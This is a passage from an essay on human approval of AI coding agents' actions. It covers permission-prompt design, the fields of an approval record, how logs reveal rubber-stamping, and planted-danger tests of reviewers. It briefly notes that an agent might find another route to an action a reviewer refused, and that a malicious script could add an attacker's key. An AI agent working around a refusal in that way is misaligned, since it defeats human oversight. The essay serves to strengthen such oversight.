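The evidence for these rules is uneven. The ledger study tested the first four together, so it can't show how much each one contributes. Salerno and colleagues recommend the fifth because practitioners told them that reversibility affects their decisions, but they didn't test whether displaying it leads to better ones. Displaying it could also make people careless, which would be harmful if the promised recovery fails.

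The developer who asked an agent to clean up old branches earlier saw only a command that selected branches by a pattern. A prompt that follows the rules would give her the following information:

| Part of the prompt | What the developer sees |
|---|---|
| Her instruction | "Clean up old branches" |
| Exact action | Delete 20 branches from the shared server, each listed by name |
| Combined effect | Colleagues lose the server copies, including three branches with changes from this week that are not in the main code |
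| Evidence | The author, latest change and merge status of each branch, with links to the repository |
| Undo | Possible only if someone has kept a copy; the agent has not made one |
| If anything changes | The approval lapses if the list grows or anyone updates a listed branch |

She can now see that the command affects the server and that three branches are in use. The prompt should also let her delete only the other seventeen. Several people in the first Magentic-UI study wanted to suggest an alternative when the agent asked for approval, not just accept or reject its proposal.

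Good information doesn't guarantee a good decision. People in Yan's experiment approved overreach that the prompt described plainly. Mitchell and colleagues warn that explanations can increase misplaced trust, and that no display will fully overcome the fatigue of a long session. But without the list of branches, even a rested and sceptical developer would have had little basis for refusing.

### When nobody can predict the effect

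The third rule is hard to follow for a command such as `cargo build`, because its effect depends on code that nobody has read. The software can instead run the command while keeping its changes separate from the user's real files. The user then reviews the actual changes.

Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, which holds an agent's file changes for the user to review before they reach the real files. After a malicious script has run, the review screen might show that it added an attacker's key to the list of people allowed to log in, and the user can reject that change. The agent can also inspect the effects of each command and undo its own mistakes. In 11 tasks with hidden side effects, agents noticed and reversed the damage in 8, and YoloFS held the changes from the other 3 for the user to review. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded about as often with YoloFS as without it and needed less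 input from users.

Holding changes back protects only against effects that the software can discard. Once a script has read a password, discarding its file changes doesn't make the password secret again, so YoloFS asks before it allows access to sensitive files. Discarding changes also can't reverse effects outside the filesystem, such as a message that has already left the company. The software still has to prompt the approver before these actions, and if it can't work out what an action will do, the prompt has to include that fact.

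More detailed prompts also take more effort to read. Participants in the ledger study rated their workload at 43.0 out of 100 with the linked summary and 27.3 with the conventional prompt. At the study's median times, two hundred conventional prompts would take about 54 minutes and two hundred linked summaries about 1 hour 51 minutes. Few developers would spend that much of a day on approvals, so an organisation that wants people to read detailed prompts has to reserve them for actions such as deleting shared branches or sending files outside the company.

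## What an approval record has to contain

A developer reads the detailed prompt about old branches, removes the three still in use from the list, and approves deleting the other seventeen. A month later, a colleague can't find one of the seventeen and asks whether anyone checked. If the software kept only her name and the word "approved", nobody can tell from the record whether she did. Financial auditors know this problem well, because companies rely on managers to review figures, and a signature is often the easiest evidence of a review to find.

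### Why auditors look past the sign-off

American law requires many larger public companies to have an outside auditor report on their internal controls, the procedures meant to keep serious mistakes out of published accounts. One common control is a management review, in which a manager compares the recorded figures with what she expected and investigates any large difference.

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects the auditors of these companies, often found that they had tested such reviews poorly. This was one of the reasons that audit firms lacked enough evidence for their opinions on internal controls in 46 of the 309 audits covered by its 2010 inspections. The PCAOB's nonbinding *Staff Audit Practice Alert No. 11* (2013) warned that confirming a sign-off provides "little or no evidence by itself" that the review was effective.

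The alert describes what an auditor could do instead at a company with four branches. Each month, the head accountant of each branch compares expenses such as wages and utilities with last year's figures and the forecast. She investigates differences above a threshold set by the chief financial officer, and the two of them discuss the results. The auditor first considers whether the threshold is low enough to catch a serious error and whether both people are competent. For selected months, the auditor then repeats the comparison using the accountant's figures, and checks whether she noticed the same differences and what she and the chief financial officer did about them.

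For this test, the auditor needs to know what the accountant examined, what should have made her ask a question and how she followed it up. Her signature is almost irrelevant. *AS 2201*, the PCAOB's current standard, ranks the usual kinds of evidence from weakest to strongest: asking people, watching them work, inspecting documents and repeating the control. Asking people is never enough by itself, so a supervisor's assurance that she always reads the replies would be weak evidence. An approval record is most useful if it lets another competent person repeat the review.

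Auditors also can't conclude that a control works just because they found no errors in the accounts. Six months without an incident is equally weak evidence that an approval process works, since the agent may not have proposed anything dangerous. If a manager relied on a computer-generated report, the auditor has to test whether the report was complete and accurate, and the summary in a permission prompt needs the same test.

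The comparison with auditing is limited because an auditor judges whether a control works in general, while the colleague with the missing branch wants to know about one deletion. PCAOB standards accept that an effective control may sometimes fail, so a sample of the developer's other approvals can't show whether the developer reviewed the deletion.

### Long lists of access rights

Access reviews are closer to batch approval of an agent's actions. Organisations periodically ask managers to confirm that each employee still needs access to certain systems and data, partly because financial and health regulations require it. In a large organisation, hundreds of managers may have to decide on hundreds of thousands of access rights.

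In *Digital Nudges for Access Reviews* (2024), Baumer, Reittinger and colleagues asked ten specialists what share of access rights in medium-sized and large organisations is unnecessary. The average estimate was 22.8%. In a real case the researchers cite, managers revoked 1.2% of the rights they reviewed. The estimate is for organisations in general, so the gap between the two figures isn't an error rate for those managers. But unless their organisation had unusually few unnecessary rights, they confirmed a lot of access that people didn't need.

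Carelessness only partly explains why managers rubber-stamp access reviews. In *To Authorize or Not Authorize*, Jaferian, Rashtian and Beznosov (2014) interviewed people about these reviews, who described them as large, frequent, technically complex and full of exceptions. The names of access rights often reveal little about what they allow. Managers also have a reason to confirm access when in doubt. Mistakenly revoking access that someone needs is soon noticed, and the manager is solely responsible, whereas confirming unneeded access may go unnoticed, and she shares responsibility with everyone who confirmed it before her.

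Better screens have improved reviewers' speed more than their accuracy. Jaferian and colleagues designed an interface, AuthzMap, to show the information a reviewer needs, such as the employee's job and the history of their access. They compared it with two commercial systems in a study with 340 participants. AuthzMap made people more efficient in five of seven tasks, but it improved accuracy in only one and reduced it in another.

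Baumer and colleagues tested a simpler change, selecting an answer in advance. They gave 102 students a one-page description of a fictional marketing department and a list of 160 access rights, half of which were excessive. The software preselected "accept" for one group, "reject" for another, and nothing for a third. Participants could change any answer.

| | No answer preselected | "Accept" preselected | "Reject" preselected |
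|---|---|---|---|
| Average time | 26 minutes | 19 minutes | 21 minutes |
| Rights revoked, out of 160 | 67.5 | 66.1 | 77.2 |
| Excessive rights among those kept | 21.0% | 20.8% | 22.9% |

A perfect reviewer would have revoked 80 rights and kept no excessive ones. Preselecting "reject" led people to revoke significantly more rights, but the quality of decisions didn't differ significantly between the groups. The students had an easier task than most managers because they had a clear guide and didn't risk annoying colleagues, yet about a fifth of the rights they kept were still excessive.

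The experiment matters for approval records because identical answers can differ as evidence of review. A manager who selects "accept" has at least acted on that item, while one who leaves a preselected "accept" in place may never have looked at it. If the record doesn't include the preselected answer, nobody can tell these cases apart later.

### The fields of a record

The audit guidance and the failures of access reviews suggest which fields to store for an approval that someone may later have to defend. Each field supports at least one of the four claims people can mean by "a human approved it."

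| Field | What to store | Claim it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Identity and authority | the person's account and role, and whether a person, a saved rule, a script or a model gave the answer | authority |
| Exact item and version | the complete command, message or file | presentation |
| What the screen displayed | a copy of the prompt, including warnings, shortened text and any preselected answer | presentation; it also limits what the person could have understood |
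| Time opened and time decided | both times, for each item | presentation |
| Evidence opened | the files, links and earlier steps the person looked at | understanding |
| Decision and reason | the option chosen and any explanation | judgement |
| Edits made | the item before and after the person changed it | understanding and judgement |
| Size of the queue | how many requests were waiting and how many the person had already answered that day | judgement, since a long queue leaves less room for it |
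| One item or many | every item the decision covered, and which ones the person opened | presentation, separately for each item |

The software can protect the second field with a fingerprint, a short code that is calculated from the content and changes if the content does. If the command that ran has a different fingerprint from the approved command, the approval didn't cover it. The record still needs the content itself, because nobody can repeat a review from a fingerprint alone.

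The record should include a copy of what the screen showed, even if it already contains the command. The command may have been several screens long, with only its beginning visible, or the developer may have relied on a summary written by the agent. Because the agent may have written some of what the developer read, the record should also identify which program or model produced each part of the display.

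The two times show how long an item was open, not how long anyone read it. In the access-rights experiment, Baumer and colleagues found no significant link between the time people spent and the quality of their decisions. The times do show some failures, such as an item that nobody opened, or an explanation that came hours before the decision, as in Escamilla's hearing. The last field keeps one click on forty replies from being recorded as forty separate approvals.

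Besides these fields, the organisation should write down, once for each kind of action, what should make a reviewer refuse it. A reviewer might refuse to let an agent delete a branch, for example, if its changes exist nowhere else. Without these criteria, an auditor can't tell whether a bad approval came from a poor review or a lenient policy. The record should also link each decision to what the agent did next. If the agent found another way to do what the reviewer had just refused, a record of the refusal alone would wrongly suggest that the agent was stopped.

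### Two records of one approval

The software could have stored the developer's decision about the old branches in either of these ways:

| | Bare record | Full record |
|---|---|---|
| Who answered | the developer's name | the developer, at a prompt, from her own account, with the right to delete branches in this repository |
| Item | `git push --delete` | the final command with 17 branch names and the latest version of each branch; its fingerprint matches the command that ran |
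| Display | – | a copy of the prompt with 20 branches, a warning about three in use and a notice that the agent had made no copies; no answer preselected |
| Time | 11:42 | opened at 11:38, decided at 11:42 |
| Evidence opened | – | the change history of five branches, including the three in use |
| Decision and reason | approved | approved after an edit: "Three have new work that isn't in main. The others are merged." |
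| Edits | – | three branches removed from the command |
| Queue | – | nothing else waiting; six requests answered earlier that day |
| Coverage | – | one decision for 17 deletions |
| What followed | – | the agent deleted those 17 branches and no others |

The bare record doesn't fully establish even that the developer authorized the command. It would also contain her name if a rule she had saved a week earlier had let the command through, or if a colleague had used her unlocked computer. The record also doesn't identify the branches, so it can't show what she was shown.

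The full record establishes authority and presentation about as well as software can, although it can't rule out that the colleague at her desk gave the approval. It is weaker evidence of understanding. She took the three branches in use off the list after the screen warned her about them, which shows that she read the warning and acted on it, but not that she would have found them herself. She opened the histories of only two of the seventeen branches she approved for deletion and relied on what the prompt displayed for the other fifteen.

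The reviewer's edit is good evidence that she used judgement, because it changed the outcome in a way that fits her stated reason. A plain "approved" with the same reason would have been less convincing, since she could have typed the reason without checking anything.

When the colleague asks about his missing branch, someone can now repeat the review. The prompt may have listed his branch as merged although his last change never reached the main code. In that case, the developer made a reasonable decision from wrong information, and the organisation needs to fix the software that checks merge status. Or the prompt may have correctly shown the branch as unmerged, and she missed it. With only the bare record, she would probably take the blame either way.

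### What "approved" can mean in Claude Code

The identity field can be hard to fill in because a coding agent can receive permission in several ways. According to Anthropic, when Claude Code runs from a script with no permission mode set, it denies any action that needs approval unless a saved rule, a hook (a script that runs automatically at set points) or a function in the developer's own program approves it. That function might ask a person, or it might approve every request. If a log labels all of these "approved", a reader can't tell whether a person was involved.

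A keystroke can be ambiguous. Pressing Shift+Tab in Claude Code normally switches the permission mode, but at the prompt for a finished plan it approves the plan, so a developer who only wanted a different mode can approve a plan by accident. She can also edit the plan in a text editor before the agent goes ahead. A record needs the option she chose, the mode before and after, and both versions of the plan. Without both versions, an auditor could mistake the developer's corrections for the agent's proposal and miss the best evidence that she read it.

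In some automated reviews, Claude Code can deny an action if a hook changes it after a model on Anthropic's server has reviewed it, because the review no longer applies. Approvals by a person should have the same check.

Developers can also start a session with an option that writes a debugging log. In auto mode, this log can show which model Claude Code used to check a command. This helps trace an automated decision, but the log contains no evidence that a person reviewed the command, and an organisation may not keep debugging logs.

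An international report by Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) treats traceable identity, auditability and human oversight as three separate principles for managing agents, and cautions that the practices behind its principles vary considerably in maturity. The separation is useful here because a log can trace every action to an account, and preserve that record perfectly, without showing that the account's owner looked at the action.

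An organisation can run a short trial to find out what its own product stores. A tester approves one action, refuses another with a comment, edits and accepts a plan, and lets a saved rule allow one action and an automated reviewer allow another. A colleague who wasn't present then tries to work out from the stored records who or what made each decision, and what information they had. If the colleague can't work something out, the organisation has to record it another way or avoid claiming it later.

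### Boilerplate, paperwork and surveillance

The reason field is the easiest to fill with meaningless text. One specialist whom Baumer and colleagues interviewed had required reviewers to write a note about each access right, and one reviewer entered question marks every time to get past the check. A note such as "Checked, no issues" pasted into forty records is harder to recognise as filler than question marks, but it is no better evidence that the reviewer checked anything.

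The interviewed specialists still thought that requiring a reason could make people reconsider, for instance when they confirm a high-risk right, but the researchers didn't test this. It seems sensible to ask for reasons only where there is something to explain, such as an approval despite a warning. A specific question may also work better than an empty box. For example, "Where else do these changes exist?" is hard to answer with a stock phrase, although people under pressure will probably still come up with one.

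Companies have long complained about the paperwork. *Perspectives on Management Review Controls* (Fogarty, Beasley and Prawitt, 2020) reports on 32 interviews about management reviews, 24 with accounting staff at eight public companies and 8 with their auditors. The staff said that detailed notes on a difficult judgement led auditors to ask more questions, which required still more notes. They saw little improvement in the reviews themselves. Organisations close to the audit profession and to financial executives paid for the study, and the staff had an interest in writing less. But their point about judgement is fair, because a longer description of someone's thinking isn't necessarily better evidence of it.

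Fogarty and colleagues still recommend documenting the information a review uses, its steps and its criteria, which mostly has to be done only once. For an agent's actions, software can fill in nearly every field except the reason, which the person types. Saving a copy of each screen may also save customers' addresses or a password, which the organisation then has to protect. Under PCAOB standards, the evidence needed increases with the risk of a control. Applying the same principle to agents would mean keeping full records only for actions such as deleting shared branches. For `npm test`, the command, the result and the rule that allowed it are enough.

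The surveillance objection is more serious. A log of when reviewers opened each item, what they clicked and how long they took is also a minute-by-minute account of their working day. A manager could use it to push slow reviewers to hurry, which would defeat the purpose of the review. If the manager rewards slowness instead, reviewers can leave items open while they do something else, or click every link without reading. In both cases the record loses its value as evidence because reviewers know how the manager will use it to judge them.

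Reviewers can benefit from a full record too, as the developer did when the prompt had misinformed her. They are more likely to see that benefit if the organisation tells them what it logs, collects data only from the approval screen, deletes the detailed timings after a fixed period and keeps them out of performance reviews. These limits make the record slightly less complete, but they also remove much of the incentive for reviewers to act in ways that merely look careful in the record.

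Someone can still produce a complete record without thinking. In the access-rights experiment, one participant in the group with "accept" preselected accepted all 160 rights, and one in the group with "reject" preselected rejected all 160. Both left a decision on every item, and the second record consists entirely of refusals, which an auditor might take as a sign of attention.

Reviewers may know when they have done badly. Participants' ratings of their own performance correlated fairly strongly with their accuracy (0.61), and Baumer and colleagues suggest asking real reviewers for such a rating. However, the students could be honest because they faced no personal consequences, and a supervisor whose approval is in dispute may not feel free to do the same. A safer check is to have a second person redo a few decisions from the stored material without seeing the original answers. Redoing a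 handful from either of those two lists would soon uncover a decision that made no sense.

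## Reading an approval log for signs of individual review

Redoing a decision properly takes about as long as making it, so an auditor usually has time to redo only a few. An approval log, which records many decisions, can help him choose which ones. Occasionally a log proves that nobody reviewed a set of items individually, but most signs of skipped review have a possible innocent explanation that he has to check first.

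### Time per item

Suppose an agent lists forty proposed actions, each described in about 60 words, and a supervisor approves them all. The list has 2,400 words, which would take her 10 minutes to read at 240 words a minute. The log shows that she approved the list 45 seconds after opening it. In that time she could have read 180 words, or three of the forty descriptions.

The supervisor may read faster than that, but even at 650 words a minute, which is closer to skimming, the list would take 3 minutes 42 seconds. Repeated wording would be a better explanation. If 50 of the 60 words are the same in every description, she has to read those once and then the ten that differ each time, for a total of 450 words. That still takes almost two minutes at 240 words a minute, but someone skimming at 650 could finish in 42 seconds. The auditor therefore has to look at the text before he can say whether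 45 seconds was too short to read it. He also needs to know whether she had seen the list before the 45 seconds began, because she may have read it in an email that morning.

An approval that came too quickly for the reviewer to have read the item rules out individual review, but a long delay doesn't prove that the reviewer read it, since an item can stay open through a lunch break. Even time spent looking at the screen doesn't prove that the reviewer checked what was on it. Salerno and colleagues cite an eye-tracking study in which developers looked longer at code labelled as written by a language model, but did not review it more thoroughly overall.

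Having less time appears to make reviews worse. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, cites research on patent examiners whose promotions left them fewer hours for each application. After a promotion, they searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less valid on average.

Word counts are a poor guide to how long a command takes to review. A developer can read `git push --delete` and a branch pattern in two seconds, but needs longer to find out which branches the pattern matches. For an action like this, the auditor can do the check a few times and use the fastest time as a rough minimum for a review.

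### Three-minute warrants in Utah

The most detailed evidence on review times comes from judges. In the United States, police usually need a judge's warrant to search someone's home. An officer submits an affidavit, and the judge decides whether it gives reasonable grounds to expect evidence of a crime. *Unwarranted Warrants?* (de Figueiredo, Hashimoto and Thorley, 2025) analysed 33,465 applications that officers in Utah submitted electronically between March 2017 and January 2020. Utah's system records the time from when the judge opens an application to the decision, so the recorded time is the most the judge could have spent on it in the system, including any time editing the warrant.

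Half of all decisions took about three minutes or less, and one approval in ten took 57 seconds or less. The affidavits that judges approved had a median length of 979 words, which takes about four minutes to read at an ordinary pace. The researchers conclude that judges skimmed at least half of these affidavits or didn't read them to the end. In a study published in 1985, observers timed 84 warrant proceedings and found a median of 2 minutes 12 seconds.

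Judges and lawyers who saw the early results offered the researchers several innocent explanations. Warrants for blood tests in drink-driving cases are short and similar. A judge may recognise a near-copy of an affidavit from an earlier case, or may only need to check the correction in a corrected application. The researchers tested each explanation by removing the warrants it applied to and measuring again.

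| Approved warrants included | Median review time |
|---|---|
| All | 2 min 50 s |
| Drink-driving warrants only | 1 min 58 s |
| All except drink-driving warrants | 3 min 11 s |
| All except those with a near-copy in the data | 2 min 38 s |
| First submissions only | 2 min 53 s |

None of these explanations accounts for much of the speed. Judges said they can skip routine passages, such as the officer's description of his own qualifications, and this fourth explanation is harder to dismiss. The researchers used a language model to isolate the facts of each case, and these facts had a median length of 465 words. An ordinary reader needs about two minutes to read that much, so a judge who took 2 minutes 50 seconds over a typical affidavit could have read the facts. The fastest approvals are therefore much stronger evidence of unread affidavits than the median one.

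If judges read everything, longer affidavits should take them longer. The correlation between length and time was only 0.069, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. That figure may understate the connection, because some applications stayed open for many hours, and a few extreme values can distort this kind of correlation. After the researchers adjusted for other factors, every 600 extra words added about a minute. To run the same check on an approval log, an auditor can group requests by length and compare the median times, which a few requests left open for hours won't affect much.

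The researchers also read a random sample of 40 warrants that judges had approved within a minute, excluding drink-driving cases and resubmissions. Some affidavits were short enough to explain the speed, but one contained nearly 2,700 words of detailed argument for entering a home at night without knocking. The judge approved it in 46 seconds, which would mean reading about 3,500 words a minute. Another judge took 39 seconds to approve a warrant for "a rose gold iPhone" that named no owner, so as written it covered any rose gold iPhone.

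In a separate random sample of 231 approved warrants, the researchers found several with thin or missing grounds, although they had expected most to be justified. An auditor can use the timings to choose which decisions to check, but has to read the requests to find out whether the reviewer made a mistake.

### Bursts and unopened files

If a log contains forty approvals a second apart, the reviewer may still have reviewed the items beforehand, for example by opening each one over half an hour and then answering them all together. The items may also be nearly the same. Utah police sometimes apply for several almost identical warrants at once, one for each suspect, and a judge who has read the first carefully can reasonably go through the others quickly. But neither explanation applies if the reviewer opened none of the items.

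In 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on rubber-stamp approval at Cigna, one of the largest American health insurers. Many states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds. At Cigna, software compared each patient's diagnosis with the tests and treatments the company accepted for it. Doctors then signed off on rejecting the mismatches in batches, without seeing the patients' records, according to former employees. One former Cigna doctor said, "We literally click and submit", and described handling 50 claims in 10 seconds. Internal documents showed that Cigna's doctors rejected more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

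An auditor can sometimes detect rubber-stamping from monthly totals alone. Naito writes the condition for proper review as V × L ≤ C, where V is the number of items, L is the time one item needs and C is the time reviewers have. One Cigna doctor rejected 121,000 claims in January and February 2022. If she had worked eight hours every weekday and done nothing else, she would have had less than ten seconds per claim. If a proper review takes five minutes, she would have had time to review about 3% of them properly.

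Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said the system was meant to speed up payment for routine screenings, and denied that doctors could use it to reject claims without examining them. The company did not answer detailed questions about the numbers. Two Cigna members then sued in federal court in California. The Hospitalist reports that they allege Cigna broke state rules requiring a thorough, fair and objective review of each claim. Cigna says it uses technology to verify coding.

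The former executive who developed the system offered a better defence, that it identified only claims Cigna had a right to reject. If the list was medically sound, a doctor who opened the file would often have reached the same answer. The burst is therefore evidence about who made the rejections, not about how many were wrong. The rejection letters were misleading on that point, since each carried a doctor's signature under a statement that the treatment was "not medically necessary". The lawyer's four seconds on Bock's file raised the same problem.

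One of those letters went to Nick van Terheyden, a doctor. His own doctor had suspected a vitamin D deficiency and ordered a $350 blood test, which confirmed it. A second Cigna doctor upheld the rejection because van Terheyden's records showed no earlier deficiency, though he could hardly have documented one without a test. Seven months after the test, an independent reviewer read his medical record and found the test justified.

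These doctors were rejecting claims, so their log would be full of refusals. An auditor who treats refusals as a sign of care would have rated them as very careful.

An unopened file is usually better evidence of rubber-stamping than a burst of approvals, because a reviewer can't have relied on something she never saw. But a log covers only the system that produced it. A developer who never clicked the link to a changed file may have had it open in her code editor, or may have written most of it herself. The prompt may also have contained everything she needed. Before drawing a conclusion, the auditor should ask which fact the decision depended on and whether the reviewer could have learned it anywhere else. For the Cigna claims, that fact would often have been in the patient's record, which former employees said the doctors did not look at.

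### Approval rates

If 1% of 1,000 requests are dangerous, a perfect reviewer who refuses only those ten approves 99%. Someone who notices half the dangerous requests approves 99.5%, and a rubber-stamper approves 100%. On a day with only 50 requests, there is about a 60% chance that none are dangerous, in which case the perfect reviewer also approves 100%. Anthropic's 97% approval figure is hard to interpret because careful and careless reviewers can have such similar approval rates.

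The share of requests that a reviewer refuses depends on three quantities:

R = p × d + (1 − p) × f

Here p is the share of requests that are dangerous, d is the detection rate (the share of dangerous requests that the reviewer refuses) and f is the share of safe requests that the reviewer refuses by mistake. A log normally gives only R. In Utah, judges refused about 7% of first applications, excluding those that officers withdrew. Assuming they never refused a good application, they caught every bad one if 7% were bad, but only about a third if 20% were. De Figueiredo and colleagues acknowledge that they had no measure of how many applications deserved refusal. Officers also learn what judges expect and write their applications to match, which would raise the approval rate even if judges were just as careful as before.

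Complaints can be rare even when reviews are unsound, which weakens the defence people sometimes give for a high approval rate, that hardly anyone complains. When the Utah review times first became public, the state's court administrator told The Salt Lake Tribune (2018) that defence lawyers could challenge a bad warrant in court, but that such challenges were rare. A defence lawyer explained that it is hard to ask a judge to rule that a colleague was wrong, and that the chance of success is often too low to be worth the trouble. Cigna estimated that only 5% of patients would appeal against its quick rejections.

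The time a reviewer spends on refusals can be more informative than their number. Utah judges took a median of 6 minutes 54 seconds to refuse an application, more than twice as long as to approve one, even though one missing requirement is enough for a refusal. The researchers think that judges open an application expecting to approve it and do so quickly if everything looks normal. Some of the extra time may have been spent typing, since the recorded time ran until the judge had entered a reason. A log that records both when a reviewer chooses an answer and when she submits it would separate review time from typing time.

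### Differences between reviewers

If several people handle similar requests, the auditor can compare them with each other instead of with an unknown ideal. In the most extreme cases in Utah, one judge's median approval time was nine or ten times that of the fastest judge in the same district. Some judges approved nearly every application, while others in their district approved fewer than 80%. These gaps suggest that not all the judges were rubber-stamping. They also make it unlikely that they all applied the same standard, unless the applications they received were very different.

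The judges probably did not all receive comparable applications. Courts assign judges to warrant duty in shifts, not at random, and several police officers told the researchers that they had held an application back until a more favourable judge came on duty. A lenient judge may therefore receive weaker applications than a strict one. Among teams that use AI agents, a developer who looks after the documentation will approve more than one who looks after the customer database. The auditor should compare reviewers only on the same kind of action, preferably in the same weeks.

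More experienced judges spent less time on the warrants they approved, about 13 seconds less for each additional year on the bench. They may be better at finding the important passage, or they may have stopped looking for it. The times alone fit both explanations.

Small samples can also mislead. A judge who refuses 7% of applications in the long run has about an 11% chance of approving 30 in a row. In an office with twenty such judges, two or three would probably approve all of their first 30 applications without having done anything wrong.

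Even a reliable difference between reviewers doesn't show which one is better. A slow reviewer may be answering email between decisions, and a strict one may be refusing safe requests. The auditor can have the same second person review a few decisions from each end of the range and see whose decisions that person agrees with.

### Missing comments and edits

A reviewer who corrects an item or asks a good question about it has almost certainly looked at it. A decision with no comment is much harder for an auditor to interpret. Software teams provide the best evidence on this, because a pull request keeps the discussion from before the merge.

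*On Autopilot?* (Gao, Banyongrakkul et al., 2026) compared pull requests from the same open-source projects over the same period. Among merged pull requests that people wrote with AI, 79.0% had no review or comment from anyone except the author and AI bots, compared with 19.8% of those that people wrote alone. The contrast was sharpest for contributors who had written none of the project's existing code. Their AI-assisted changes were merged in about four hours on average, compared with 3.7 days for changes written without AI.

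Merging a pull request without comment looks like rubber-stamping, but a project's maintainer can also read a two-line fix, find nothing wrong and merge it silently. The researchers suspect that people mostly used AI for easy tasks, although they didn't test this. Their data also show that AI use alone can't explain the silent merges. Among merged pull requests that an agent's own account had opened, with no human co-author, fewer than 2% had no human comment or review.

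Other researchers have found more discussion of AI-written code than of human-written code. In *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026), pull requests from all five agents studied merged faster on average than human ones, but those from four of the five drew more comments. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code. However, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that across 224 organisations, people reviewed AI pull requests less often than others, by a median of 8.1 percentage points. The gap vanished when the analysis was weighted by contributor, which suggests that a few very productive people account for most of it. An auditor who finds a low rate of comments should therefore check whether it comes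 from the whole team or from two or three members.

Following one organisation over time avoids some of these problems. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a software company between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer. The company met the goal after ten months, and by then it labelled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-authored.

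The number of pull requests per reviewer doubled as well. Within months of the announcement, automated reviewers covered more pull requests than people did, and a growing share of the remaining human reviews were approvals without a comment. The additional pull requests were larger and contained proportionally more new features and bug fixes, which should have given reviewers more to discuss, so easier work is a poor explanation for the missing comments.

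However, the company didn't have to undo a larger share of its changes, and fixes after merging stayed flat. This is some evidence that the thinner reviews did little harm, perhaps because automated reviewers caught what people had previously caught. It isn't conclusive, since a company can undo only the mistakes somebody notices, and some take longer than a few months to be noticed.

Comments need checking before anyone counts them. At this company, bots produced about 38% of the entries in the review log and about half of all comments. A comment under a person's name may also be AI-generated. In the survey for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 39% to 46% of developers said they used AI to generate review comments with a person involved, and 13% to 23% said they let AI do it autonomously. A comment is better evidence of review if it refers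 to something specific in the change and led the author to revise the change.

For approvals of an agent's actions, the auditor also has to know what the approval screen let people do. If a permission prompt doesn't let people ask questions or edit the command, the auditor can't infer anything from the lack of questions and edits about the person who answered it.

### Decline through a shift

Reviewers are likely to decide faster and refuse less as they tire during the day. An auditor can check for this by sorting decisions by how many the reviewer had already made that day and comparing the early ones with the late ones. The requests may also have changed during the day, which could explain some or all of the difference.

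Suppose a developer answers 40 prompts in the morning, 20 for deletions and 20 for test runs, and another 40 in the afternoon, 4 for deletions and 36 for test runs. She always spends 60 seconds on a deletion and 5 seconds on a test run. Her average falls by two-thirds, from 32.5 seconds in the morning to 10.5 in the afternoon, although she is as careful as before. An auditor who compares deletions only with deletions will see no decline.

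A decline in review time that remains within one kind of action is more worrying, especially if refusals also become rarer. Practice could still explain part of it, since the thirtieth request to delete a merged branch is easier to read than the first. If fatigue is the cause, her review times should lengthen again after a break or overnight, whereas the effect of practice should last into the next morning.

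The log may also leave out the work that made the reviewer tired. Besides search warrants, Utah judges on warrant duty handled arrest warrants, protective orders and early bail decisions, often late at night. A log of search warrants would include none of that other work. If a developer spent three hours in meetings before her first prompt, her approval log would omit those too.

### When reviewers know the measures

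The detailed timings in an approval record and the other signs of review become weaker evidence when managers judge reviewers by them. He and colleagues cite the rule that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target, and the company they studied is an example. Its merged pull requests doubled as planned, but that count did not reflect the change in who was reviewing them. The pressure was more direct at Cigna, where doctors received a monthly scorecard showing how fast they had cleared these claims.

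If an organisation flags every approval that takes less than ten seconds, a reviewer can open the request, wait, and approve it after eleven. An auditor may notice that many approval times fall just above the limit, or that the reviewer spends no longer on a 400-word request than on a 20-word one. A patient reviewer can hide these patterns too by leaving long requests open for longer.

Reviewers can fake refusals just as easily. De Figueiredo and colleagues considered whether judges might turn down a few warrants at random to keep officers honest, and thought it implausible. Random refusals are more plausible from a reviewer whose manager asks why they have approved everything for a month. The approval rate wouldn't show that the refusals were random, just as it couldn't distinguish the careful developer from the careless one when both approved 97% of their prompts.

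It is therefore safer to use these signs only to choose which decisions a second person will redo, and not to set a minimum time or a quota of refusals. For a refusal, that person can start by checking what happened to the request afterwards. In Utah, about 70% of the applications that a judge refused or the officer withdrew were later resubmitted and approved. If the officers had added missing facts before resubmitting, the refusals had done some good, but the researchers couldn't check because the state deletes unsuccessful applications within about six months. An organisation that keeps the requests its reviewers refuse can compare each one with the version they later approved. If the two are the same, the reviewer should be able to explain why she approved a request she had previously refused.

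## Testing reviewers with planted dangerous actions

An auditor can't calculate a reviewer's detection rate from an approval log without knowing which requests were dangerous. The auditor can measure it with planted cases, which are harmless test requests made to look dangerous and mixed in with real ones. Whoever plants them knows in advance that the reviewer should refuse them.

A planted test would distinguish between the two developers who each approved 97% of their prompts. If an auditor planted ten dangerous commands for each of them, the careful developer would probably refuse nearly all ten and the other very few. The auditor wouldn't need to interpret reading times or missing comments, but would learn only how the developers respond to the kinds of danger planted.

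### Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers

In August 2026, Anthropic published a test of this kind on permission prompts. It hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded the tester's answer. Approving the command did no damage because only the displayed text had changed.

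The testers refused the command in 143 of 1,053 cases, or 13.6% (95% confidence interval: about 11.6% to 15.8%). Claude Code's automated review blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The gap is far too large to be due to chance in which people the vendor recruited.

Anthropic also reported that automated review blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, while testers refused only 6 that automated review allowed. The other counts follow by subtraction:

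| | Automated review blocked | Automated review allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

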